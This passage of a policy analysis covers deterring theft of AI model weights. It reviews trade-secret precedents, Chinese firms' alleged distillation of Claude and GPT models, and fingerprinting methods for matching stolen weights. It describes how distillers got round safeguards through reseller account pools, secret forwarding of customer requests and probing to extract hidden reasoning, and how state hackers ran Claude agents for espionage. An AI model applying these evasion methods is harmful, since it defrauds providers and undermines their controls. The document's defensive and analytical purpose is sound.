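An import ban hurts a firm that has American customers, and export restrictions hurt one that relies on the suppliers they cover. A fine is easiest to collect from a firm that has assets in the United States or wants to keep doing business there, which may be why UMC settled. Export restrictions are the most flexible of the three, since they can hurt a firm that sells nothing in America and never appears in an American court.

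An AI company that used stolen weights might be exposed in all three ways if it had foreign subscribers and investors and needed American chips. But a company that already expected to lose access to those chips would have less to fear.

Penalties on companies that use stolen secrets can also affect the thief. Companies that fear these penalties will pay less for stolen secrets or refuse to buy them, which makes speculative theft like i-Soon's less profitable. The penalties do little to discourage a hacker on a government salary, or a firm that does not know its supplier is a thief.

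The beneficiary's foreign customers may also protect it. Mondaq's *Carbon and Alloy Steel* reports that several of Baosteel's customers, including makers of metal cans, wrote to the trade commission in support of the Chinese producers. Some said Baosteel's products were better than American ones. U.S. Steel had made such opposition likely by asking for a ban on all Chinese carbon and alloy steel, most of which had nothing to do with the stolen research. Businesses that had built software on a cheap foreign model might similarly object if a government tried to ban it.

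### Whether later thieves were deterred

Prosecutors expected the Sinovel case to discourage others. One said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* that the verdict sent "a strong and clear message". There is little evidence that it deterred later thefts.

According to the indictment, Ho took Micron's files more than two years after Sinovel was charged, before leaving the company in October 2015. This is an imperfect test of deterrence, because no court had yet convicted Sinovel and engineers in Taiwan may never have heard of the case. After Sinovel's conviction, the US Trade Representative's office cited Carbon Black, a security company, to support its claim that Chinese cyber theft was increasing. FreightWaves reports that Carbon Black had found a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers in the third quarter of 2018. But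 hackers rather than insiders carried out those attacks, and the quarter ended a month before the restrictions on Jinhua. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* shows that insider theft also continued, in this case of AI secrets.

We can't tell from this how many companies turned down stolen material because they feared being punished as Sinovel was. But the threat was not very strong. The South China Morning Post notes that the United States has convicted many individuals of such thefts but has rarely prosecuted Chinese companies. A firm in Sinovel's position that put its chance of conviction at one in four would have expected to pay about $15 million, while avoiding even a tenth of its bill from AMSC would have saved it more than $80 million. Losing business in America would add to the cost, but mainly for firms that did a lot of business there.

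U.S. Steel's withdrawal probably weakened the threat further by showing that a company could lose its research to hackers, watch a competitor launch a similar product and still fail to prove its case. The withdrawal started an argument among trade lawyers about whether existing law could deter economic espionage by state-controlled groups, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Following U.S. Steel move, analysts assess state of trade-secret theft tools*.

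The restrictions on Jinhua were severe enough to worry other firms, and they could reduce the benefit of a theft even if they deterred nobody. But an honest competitor might fear them almost as much as a thief would, which weakens them as a deterrent. Firms may have learned from Sinovel's mistake of installing the stolen code in Massachusetts. A company that offered a stolen model only to customers in its own country would give up foreign sales, but the model's developer would find it much harder to examine the copy.

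## Public accusations that Chinese firms distilled American AI models

During 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then the US government publicly accused several Chinese AI developers of distillation, which copies some of a model's capabilities by training another model on its answers. Distillation does not involve stealing weights, but these accusations are still the nearest AI precedent for an accusation of weight theft. Chinese developers might gain a great deal from a stolen American model, and an accusation of weight theft could well involve the same companies and the US and Chinese governments.

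Researchers often distil models openly. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models.

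### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that ran networks of fake accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

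Anthropic had better evidence than most hacking victims because the suspects had to keep sending it requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

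Outsiders cannot check these matches, since Anthropic described them without publishing the records. Anthropic also competes with the three firms and used the accusation to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it had long supported. OpenAI, another competitor, made a similar claim that month. According to Defense One (2026), it told members of a congressional committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. OpenAI's memo also suggested that its efforts to block distillation had not ended the problem (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*).

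### From a White House memorandum to a joint advisory

The US government made its first formal accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (PBS, 2026), but named no companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised to share information with American developers, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

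In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

The most detailed accusation followed on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms that Anthropic had named. The agencies list the American models that each firm allegedly used and the skills it wanted to copy, such as software engineering. But in their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they do not explain how they know.

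Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and neither American model came out until the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the period wrong. Either way, Beijing could use the discrepancy to cast doubt on the rest of the accusation.

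How much the firms gained from distillation is also disputed. The agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot had told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

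### Awareness and direction

None of these accusers claimed that Beijing had ordered the distillation. The three agencies went furthest, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they were alleging only that Beijing probably knew about it.

Chinese policy encourages distillation. In January eight government agencies published guidance that supports it for industrial uses, although the official documents Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models. The Chinese state also uses some of the resulting technology. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek's technology. This makes the army a customer, but it is not evidence that the army commissioned the distillation.

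The gap matters less here than it did in the hacking cases, because the companies that allegedly copied the models also profited from them. Washington could punish those companies without proving that Beijing was involved, as it did with the beneficiaries of stolen trade secrets.

### What the accused firms did next

If the February accusation deterred anyone, it should have made the three named firms stop or discouraged other firms from doing the same.

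| Firm | Exchanges that Anthropic reported in February | Reported activity after February |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million exchanges with Claude, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Further distillation of Claude |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Unclear; the agencies' account covers late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Not named | More than 151 million exchanges with Claude, May to July |
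| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026 |

At least two of the three firms continued distilling. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the later counts. Moonshot's count was nearly seven times its February figure, although Anthropic did not say what period the February figure covered and may since have become better at detecting distillation. The agencies also found that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only in June.

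Moonshot and DeepSeek had also changed their methods. Both had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. These firms evidently thought Claude's answers were worth a lot of effort even after Anthropic had publicly named the firms.

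Other firms were not visibly discouraged either. After Anthropic accused three of its competitors, Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, with more than nine times as many exchanges in three months as Anthropic had attributed to all three in February. Z.AI drew heavily on GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released after the February accusation. Both firms may have started distilling before the accusation, and the agencies date some of Alibaba's activity to late 2025. The accusation was therefore perhaps more a reason to stop than a warning against starting, but neither firm stopped.

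Nobody knows how much the firms would have distilled without the accusations. Anthropic could close accounts but not impose sanctions, so its February post tests attribution with almost no punishment behind it. The April memorandum, which came before the May to July figures, added only a vague threat. Later in the year, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection of outputs began. This suggests that they had become cautious because they feared consequences.

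### China's defence of distillation

On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations baseless, but it went beyond Beijing's usual denial of hacking by defending distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests and their restrictive terms of use. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* gives the statement in English.

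Better attribution would not settle this dispute. If the agencies proved beyond doubt that every disputed exchange came from Alibaba, Beijing could still say that Alibaba had done nothing wrong. The ministry's argument is weaker as a defense of the methods. Anthropic alleges that resellers created accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the purpose of the questions.

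Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry had issued a similar warning in July, after reports that American officials were considering sanctions. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. Those startups could become a domestic obstacle to sanctions, much as Baosteel's customers did when U.S. Steel sought an import ban.

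Each side was trying to deter the other, and Washington had reason to take China's threat seriously. In early August, China had responded to other American restrictions by tightening export controls on drone parts and banning dealings with several American organisations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

### Penalties by December 2026

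The main proposal in Congress was the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved on 22 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies distilling American models and the resellers helping them, and would create a public list of offenders. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put each offender on the Entity List, whose export restrictions threatened Fujian Jinhua's memory factory. The president could also choose to freeze an offender's American assets.

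| Measure | Aimed at distillation? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions on the accused firms | Yes | None by mid-October; still a proposal in mid-November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Yes | Approved in committee in April; not law in mid-November |
| Licences for Chinese firms' use of overseas computing power | No | In force from 19 November |
| Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | No | Cleared for the defence bill in early December |

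By mid-October, no sanctions or export restrictions had followed specifically from the accusations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the distillation act and restrict the firms. Lin's December account of the pressures on Moonshot and Z.AI describes blocked distillation and tighter chip controls, but no sanctions. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act was not among the three bills congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence package.

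The government could already have punished the firms without the act by putting them on the Entity List. Lawfare (2026) had predicted that the Trump administration would probably not damage relations with China over distillation, and argued that it lacked the leverage to change much. The prediction fits the outcome so far, which resembles the shelving of sanctions over Salt Typhoon.

But Washington was willing to hurt Chinese AI firms in other ways. The rule on overseas computing requires some data centres to get a licence before giving companies headquartered in China remote access to large amounts of advanced computing power. It took effect during an international summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi were expected to meet. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to sources quoted in The Business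 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A loss on that scale might deter distillation if only distillers suffered it. The rule covers Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so it gives them no reason to stop. But officials will decide licence applications case by case and could favour firms that do not distil American models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, argued after the April memorandum that the government should address the link between distillation and access to chips.

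The three chip bills are also poor evidence that the accusations led to punishment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces that month's push for tighter controls to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a woman American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

Just Security's article defends the distillation act's optional sanctions, arguing that a president who can delay them has something to bargain with. Washington could withhold the sanctions if the firms stopped and made commitments that others could verify. This is a good argument for getting firms to end existing campaigns, but it is less convincing for preventing new ones, since Baliga and colleagues found that a defender generally deters more attacks by committing itself in advance. Because the sanctions are optional, a president could also give them up for a trade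 deal.

### Making distillation harder

The September advisory contained no penalties. The agencies advised American AI companies to take three denial measures: look for suspicious accounts and requests, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

Altering answers to suspected distillers could deter distillation as well as hinder it. A distiller that knows some of its data may be spoiled has to check all of it, which makes distillation more expensive even if the developer rarely alters anything. But the agencies also found that Chinese companies already test answers for signs of such countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

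Anthropic had tightened its identity checks in February for the account types that distillers abused most often, such as those for students, security researchers and startups. It also hides Claude's detailed reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. Neither measure stopped the campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Another firm sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the firm used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

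Blocking distillation nevertheless seems to have achieved more than the accusations did. An unnamed source told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship model, due in November, was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is only one source's account, and Z.AI released a smaller model that month which it claims performs as well as much larger ones. If the source is right, Z.AI was having trouble distilling American models but had not been deterred from trying. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that blocking distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power, because they use other models' outputs to refine their intermediate releases.

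American companies could do more by sharing information, but Just Security's article explains that some fear breaking competition law if they cooperate too closely with rivals. A bill introduced in October would have the government's standards agency work with industry on voluntary defences against distillation (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Such measures are easier to pass than sanctions because they require nothing of China and give it little to retaliate against.

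### What carries over to stolen weights

Several obstacles to punishing distillation would also apply to weight theft. Alibaba or Moonshot could use a stolen model commercially. Washington would consider the same export restrictions and asset freezes, and Beijing could threaten the same retaliation. The timing might be just as awkward. The Next Web noted that Kratsios issued his memorandum three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and the joint advisory preceded further talks by a few weeks. Since the US government held back in response to 151 million exchanges, it might also hold back after the theft of a single file.

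An accusation of weight theft would have a stronger legal basis than one of distillation. Breaking into a network to copy weights is a crime, and if a company profited, the theft would also fall under the commitment Xi made in 2015. Beijing could not defend the theft as standard industry practice and would probably deny it instead, so proof would matter more than it does in the distillation dispute.

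Stealing weights is also more serious than distillation, which cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities and still requires the distiller to train its own model. This might justify a heavier penalty, but deterrence would also require one because the thief would gain more.

Distillers have to query a model repeatedly, which gives its developer many chances to identify them and cut them off before they have all the answers they want, whereas someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once.

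Moonshot's conduct shows another way that a suspect model's answers could mislead. An investigator who questioned Kimi while Moonshot was forwarding requests might have received Claude's answers, including any watermark, although Moonshot did not have Claude's weights. In the invented case, Aldermoor would need to rule this out before concluding that Tessaly had its model. It could check its records for questions that Tessaly sent through a reseller, or ask a court to let it examine the file.

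Better defences against distillation could also make weights more attractive to steal, because an intruder may be able to copy the weights of a model that a company cannot query and so cannot distil. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public.

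## What proof of weight theft would add when intrusion is presumed

Distillation leaves a trail of requests in the developer's records, but there is little public evidence about weight theft, and Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases are known. Yet many officials and people in the industry assume that foreign spies have already infiltrated the leading American developers. Proof of a theft would therefore reach a government that already suspected one. How much the proof added to deterrence would depend on how far it changed the government's beliefs and willingness to act.

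### What is known about thefts from AI developers

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their weights. He warned that such a theft could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click. Congress probably has no reliable count of such attempts, since a congressman in his position had to ask the companies.

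The government may not have proof of weight theft. In April, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies whether they would notify the government if they suspected that a foreign actor had copied their weights. They told any company without a notification policy to say so and explain why. They also asked how many people had access to the weights and whether the company believed it could protect them from China. The letter is reproduced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

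The best-documented theft was of plans for AI infrastructure rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he was building AI companies in China. If a Chinese company had used them to build a data centre, no test of its AI models would have revealed the theft.

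In December 2026 the New York Times reported on a wider range of spying, based on court documents and more than 20 interviews. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarises the findings. A woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym and turned up near his hotel the next day. Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy. One member of the team said suspected attempts to seduce or befriend employees for information had almost doubled in a year.

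The report also covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October for allegedly hiding a recording device in a meeting room. Investigators reportedly found hundreds of audio files on his computer. He pleaded not guilty. Although prosecutors could link him to the recordings, they said they had no evidence that he was working for a foreign government.

The Trump administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up under Biden to pursue theft of strategic technology and breaches of export controls. The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose 42 per cent in 2025. More arrests may worry potential recruits inside American companies, but they do little to deter a foreign agency whose officers stay in their own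 country.

### Who presumes that spies are inside

Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumed in March 2025 that foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from AI companies. He worried mainly about algorithmic secrets, some only a few lines long, and pointed to China's history of industrial espionage. Anthropic was asking the government for help with security at the time, so it had an interest in stressing the danger.

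Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October 2026 that the United States faced both commercial and state-sponsored espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Clayton has access to secret evidence, but his example was Alfozan, whom prosecutors had not linked to any government.

The boldest claim came from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, who was "90% sure" that China had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports that he offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist, called the claim very irresponsible. Coxon said that colleagues talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke. He named no suspects and acknowledged that he was not an expert in security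 procedures, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026). His figure is best read as one former employee's level of suspicion.

Others infer from the cases that come to light that more go undetected. After Alfozan's arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt said "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", quoted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. His ratio is a rule of thumb, and his firm sells threat assessments.

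Observed attacks give the presumption a better basis. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that Chinese hackers have targeted proprietary AI research and models. In September 2026 Google found that the targets included both AI developers and government, military, healthcare and media organisations that use AI. This establishes that the hackers want such material, but not how often they get it.

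It is therefore reasonable to presume that China and other states are trying to penetrate AI developers, and quite likely that some have succeeded. But an intruder may not have stolen the weights. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a Chinese spy works at a developer, and thinks there is a one in three chance that such a spy has copied the weights. The official then puts the probability of this theft at only 30 per cent, so proof that the weights had left the developer could still change the official's mind a great deal.

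### What a matching model proves

The most direct test compares the two weight files. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It then measures how the change affects the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the processing of others. Models from the same family react similarly. With 60 sentence pairs, related models scored above 0.98 out of 1 and unrelated families below 0.22.

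The similarity survives a lot of further training. One model derived from Meta's Llama 2 still scored 0.986 after its developers trained it on another 700 billion tokens, while an older test that compared the weights directly gave only about 0.5. A thief could not rely on ordinary retraining to hide where a model came from. But the examiner needs the suspect file, and a foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to hand it over.

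Identifying a model is harder for an examiner who has only its answers. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked each model 20 questions four times and compared its answers with stored answers from 115 known models. Their method picked the right model 81 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent with a trained classifier, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. But an operator can change how random a model's answers are, which can alter them as much as switching to another model.

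In these tests, the right model was also always among the 115 candidates. The method picks the nearest known model, so it would return one of them even if the suspect model were entirely new. An accuser would need a separate threshold for deciding that none of the candidates matched.

Even a perfect match between two models' weights proves only a common origin. The similarity score is the same whichever model the examiner treats as the original, so it cannot show whether model A came from model B, B came from A, or both came from a third model. Dated training records could settle that. The match would still not identify the person who copied the file or the government that wanted it.

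Watermarks have a further weakness if spies have been inside a developer for years. Zhang and colleagues point out that a mark cannot protect a copy stolen before the developer added the mark. An insider might also steal the key that reveals the mark, and could then remove the mark or put it into another firm's model.

### The fingerprint accusation against Huawei

In 2025 a group calling itself Honest AGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had said it trained Pangu from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claims that Huawei "upcycled" the Alibaba model, which means turning it into a larger model made of several specialised parts and then training it further.

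Their test uses four tables of numbers that each layer of a model contains, called the query, key, value and output matrices. For each type of matrix M, they calculate how widely the numbers vary in every layer l and list the results:

S = [std(M₁), std(M₂), …, std(M_L)]

Here std is the standard deviation and L is the number of layers. They rescale each list so that only its shape matters, then calculate the correlation between the two models' lists. A correlation of 1 means the numbers rise and fall together from layer to layer, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

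Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose history was known. An Nvidia model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 had almost the same pattern as its parent, and so did a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one.

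This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison is small. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, some of them related. A test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a hundred would have about an even chance of making no mistakes in a sample this small. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a low score does not rule out a relationship. Pangu's score of 0.927 is only slightly above the top of that range.

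Yoon and colleagues also claimed more than their test could prove when they wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, because a correlation between two files is not evidence of what anyone knew.

Huawei denied in July 2025 that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the accusation. Alibaba had released the model in question, Qwen-2.5 14B, for anyone to download, so Huawei would not have needed to steal it. Even if the fingerprint was right, Huawei's offence would have been failing to credit Alibaba or misdescribing how it had made Pangu.

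Outsiders could examine this accusation because both companies had published their weights. With a closed model such as Aldermoor's, only the developer could run the test. Aldermoor could publish its fingerprint, which in this method is four numbers per layer, but a thief would then know what to alter. It might do better to let an examiner trusted by several governments inspect both sets of weights in private.

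### What greater certainty is worth

As in the earlier calculation, assume that the victim detects half of all thefts and that its benefit from correct retaliation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 of the penalty. If a fingerprint raises the government's belief in the suspect's guilt from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of retaliation after detection rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The attacker's cutoff, the gain above which it attacks, then rises from 0.40 to 0.49 of the penalty.

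That calculation assumes that every government would retaliate if it were sure enough. Suppose instead that the attacker sees a 70 per cent chance that the government it faces would not retaliate even when certain, perhaps to protect a trade truce. The cutoff is then 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.12, and the better evidence raises it only to 0.147.

| Share of possible governments that would never retaliate | Cutoff at belief 0.90 | Cutoff at belief 0.99 |
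|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| 35% | 0.260 | 0.319 |
| 70% | 0.120 | 0.147 |

Halving the share of governments that would hold back, to 35 per cent, raises the cutoff from 0.12 to 0.26 without any new evidence. That increase is about five times the gain from the fingerprint. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because nobody knows the real share or how Beijing would judge it.

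The result also depends on the starting belief. If the government were initially only 60 per cent sure, with unwillingness at 70 per cent, the cutoff would be 0.03, and proof that raised belief to 0.99 would multiply that cutoff by five. On these assumptions, an official who put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent would never retaliate. Proof therefore adds little when a government is already nearly sure who stole its companies' weights, and much more when it presumes only that spies are somewhere inside.

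A fingerprint could also reveal thefts that the developer would otherwise miss. If it raised detection from 0.5 to 0.75 and left belief at 0.90, the cutoff with 70 per cent unwillingness would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. This gain is larger than the one from greater certainty, but it requires the newly discovered thefts to be as easy to attribute as those the developer already detects.

Presumption can also weaken deterrence by exposing a state to punishment whether or not it steals. Suppose a state faces a 12 per cent chance of penalties if it steals and an 8 per cent chance if it does not, because Washington suspects it anyway. Stealing then adds only four percentage points to its risk. If Washington waited for proof before imposing these penalties, an innocent state's risk might fall to almost zero, and stealing would add close to the full 12 points. Proof would then strengthen deterrence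 by letting a state largely avoid penalties if it did not steal, though only if the fingerprint rarely matched a model by mistake.

### When proof could change the response

In the table, unwillingness is fixed, but evidence might reduce it. Some governments hold back because their allies would not join them or because voters would not accept the consequences. A clear match might help persuade both.

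Fingerprint evidence is also easier to share than most intelligence. American officials could let allies watch an examiner compare two models without revealing informants or access to foreign networks. Beijing often answers accusations by asking for objective evidence, and a test that others could repeat would be harder to dismiss than a statement of high confidence.

In court, a match could supply the proof of use that U.S. Steel lacked against Baosteel. A judge would still want to know how often the test is wrong, and the firm could argue, as Tessaly did in the invented case, that it bought the model in good faith.

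Matching a product to stolen weights would be most useful when nobody had suspected the firm that benefited. A developer that had seen no intrusion might recognise its model in a foreign product, and its government could then put the firm behind that product under export restrictions without proving who took the file.

Proof of weight theft would matter little to some thieves. A state that expects to be blamed has already planned for suspicion. Stronger evidence that the GRU was behind NotPetya would have added little to the pressure on the agency, which was already under American sanctions. In the example, the cutoff still cannot exceed 0.5 as long as half of all thefts go undetected. Nobody could match a stolen copy to the original if an intelligence service kept the copy on a closed network.

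Better evidence may not change a government's response if it already knows the culprit but fears retaliation. The United States reportedly shelved the Salt Typhoon sanctions while it depended on Chinese rare earths, and a fingerprint would not have reduced that dependence.

### A stolen copy without a thief

A match that reveals a theft but not the thief can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues found that such detection can do so by making the available evidence harder to interpret.

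Suppose a test recognises only unaltered copies of model weights, and officials have found ten such copies in Chinese online services over the years. The Chinese state took nine, and an unconnected broker sold the tenth. After a match, officials are therefore 90 per cent sure the state was responsible. If every government is willing to retaliate when it is confident enough, governments do so in eight cases out of ten.

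A more sensitive test then finds ten altered copies as well. The state took four of them, and brokers sold the other six. Officials can only query the services from outside, so they cannot tell the altered copies from the unaltered ones. The state is now responsible for 13 of the 20 cases, so officials' confidence that it is behind any given match falls to 65 per cent, and they retaliate after only three matches in ten. The state therefore suffers about four retaliations for thirteen detected thefts, whereas with the old test it would have suffered about seven for nine.

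A third country could exploit this by stealing a model and passing it to a Chinese firm through a broker, knowing that the firm's product would later produce a genuine match. The GRU had to imitate North Korean code to make its attack on the Winter Olympics look North Korean. Someone who planted real weights would not have to forge anything in the model, though investigators might still trace the payment or the broker.

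Officials can limit the damage by treating a match as evidence of possession and looking for separate evidence before blaming a state. They could still restrict the firm that sells the model. But they would have to resist political pressure to name a culprit as soon as the match became public.

### AI agents and state sponsorship

Identifying a sponsor might become harder as hackers hand more work to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002 (Shalev 2026, *Xi Sells 'Open' AI. His Hackers Already Used Ours Against Us*), had used the company's Claude coding tool against about 30 targets. Anthropic said that AI had performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign.

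Some security specialists doubted that figure. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler of Phobos Group wanted to see logs, and Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence thought the tools sped up familiar methods without changing the threat much. Their objections mostly concerned what the AI had done, but Anthropic's claim about which state was behind the campaign also depended on evidence that outsiders could not check.

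Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its service. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies that make the models do not report criminal misuse. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discusses a July 2026 attack on Taiwan. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source.

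Hackers who run an openly released model on their own machines deprive investigators of evidence an AI company might have had, but investigators of earlier attacks never had that evidence. Mandiant, for example, identified Unit 61398 without help from any AI company. Investigators would also learn little about the sponsor from identifying the model, since a criminal in Brazil and an officer in Shanghai can both download DeepSeek.

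Some hackers who use AI have still left other evidence. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, obtained scripts and logs from hackers it linked to the Chinese government, although it could not always tell which model they had used. Researchers also found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a small company that sold hacking tools to at least four groups. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found operators' logs and victims' source code on 13 servers in Hong Kong, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). AI agents may even leave better evidence than people do, because operators have to give them written instructions. But careful operators will delete these records, so evidence is probably harder to find than the known cases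 suggest.

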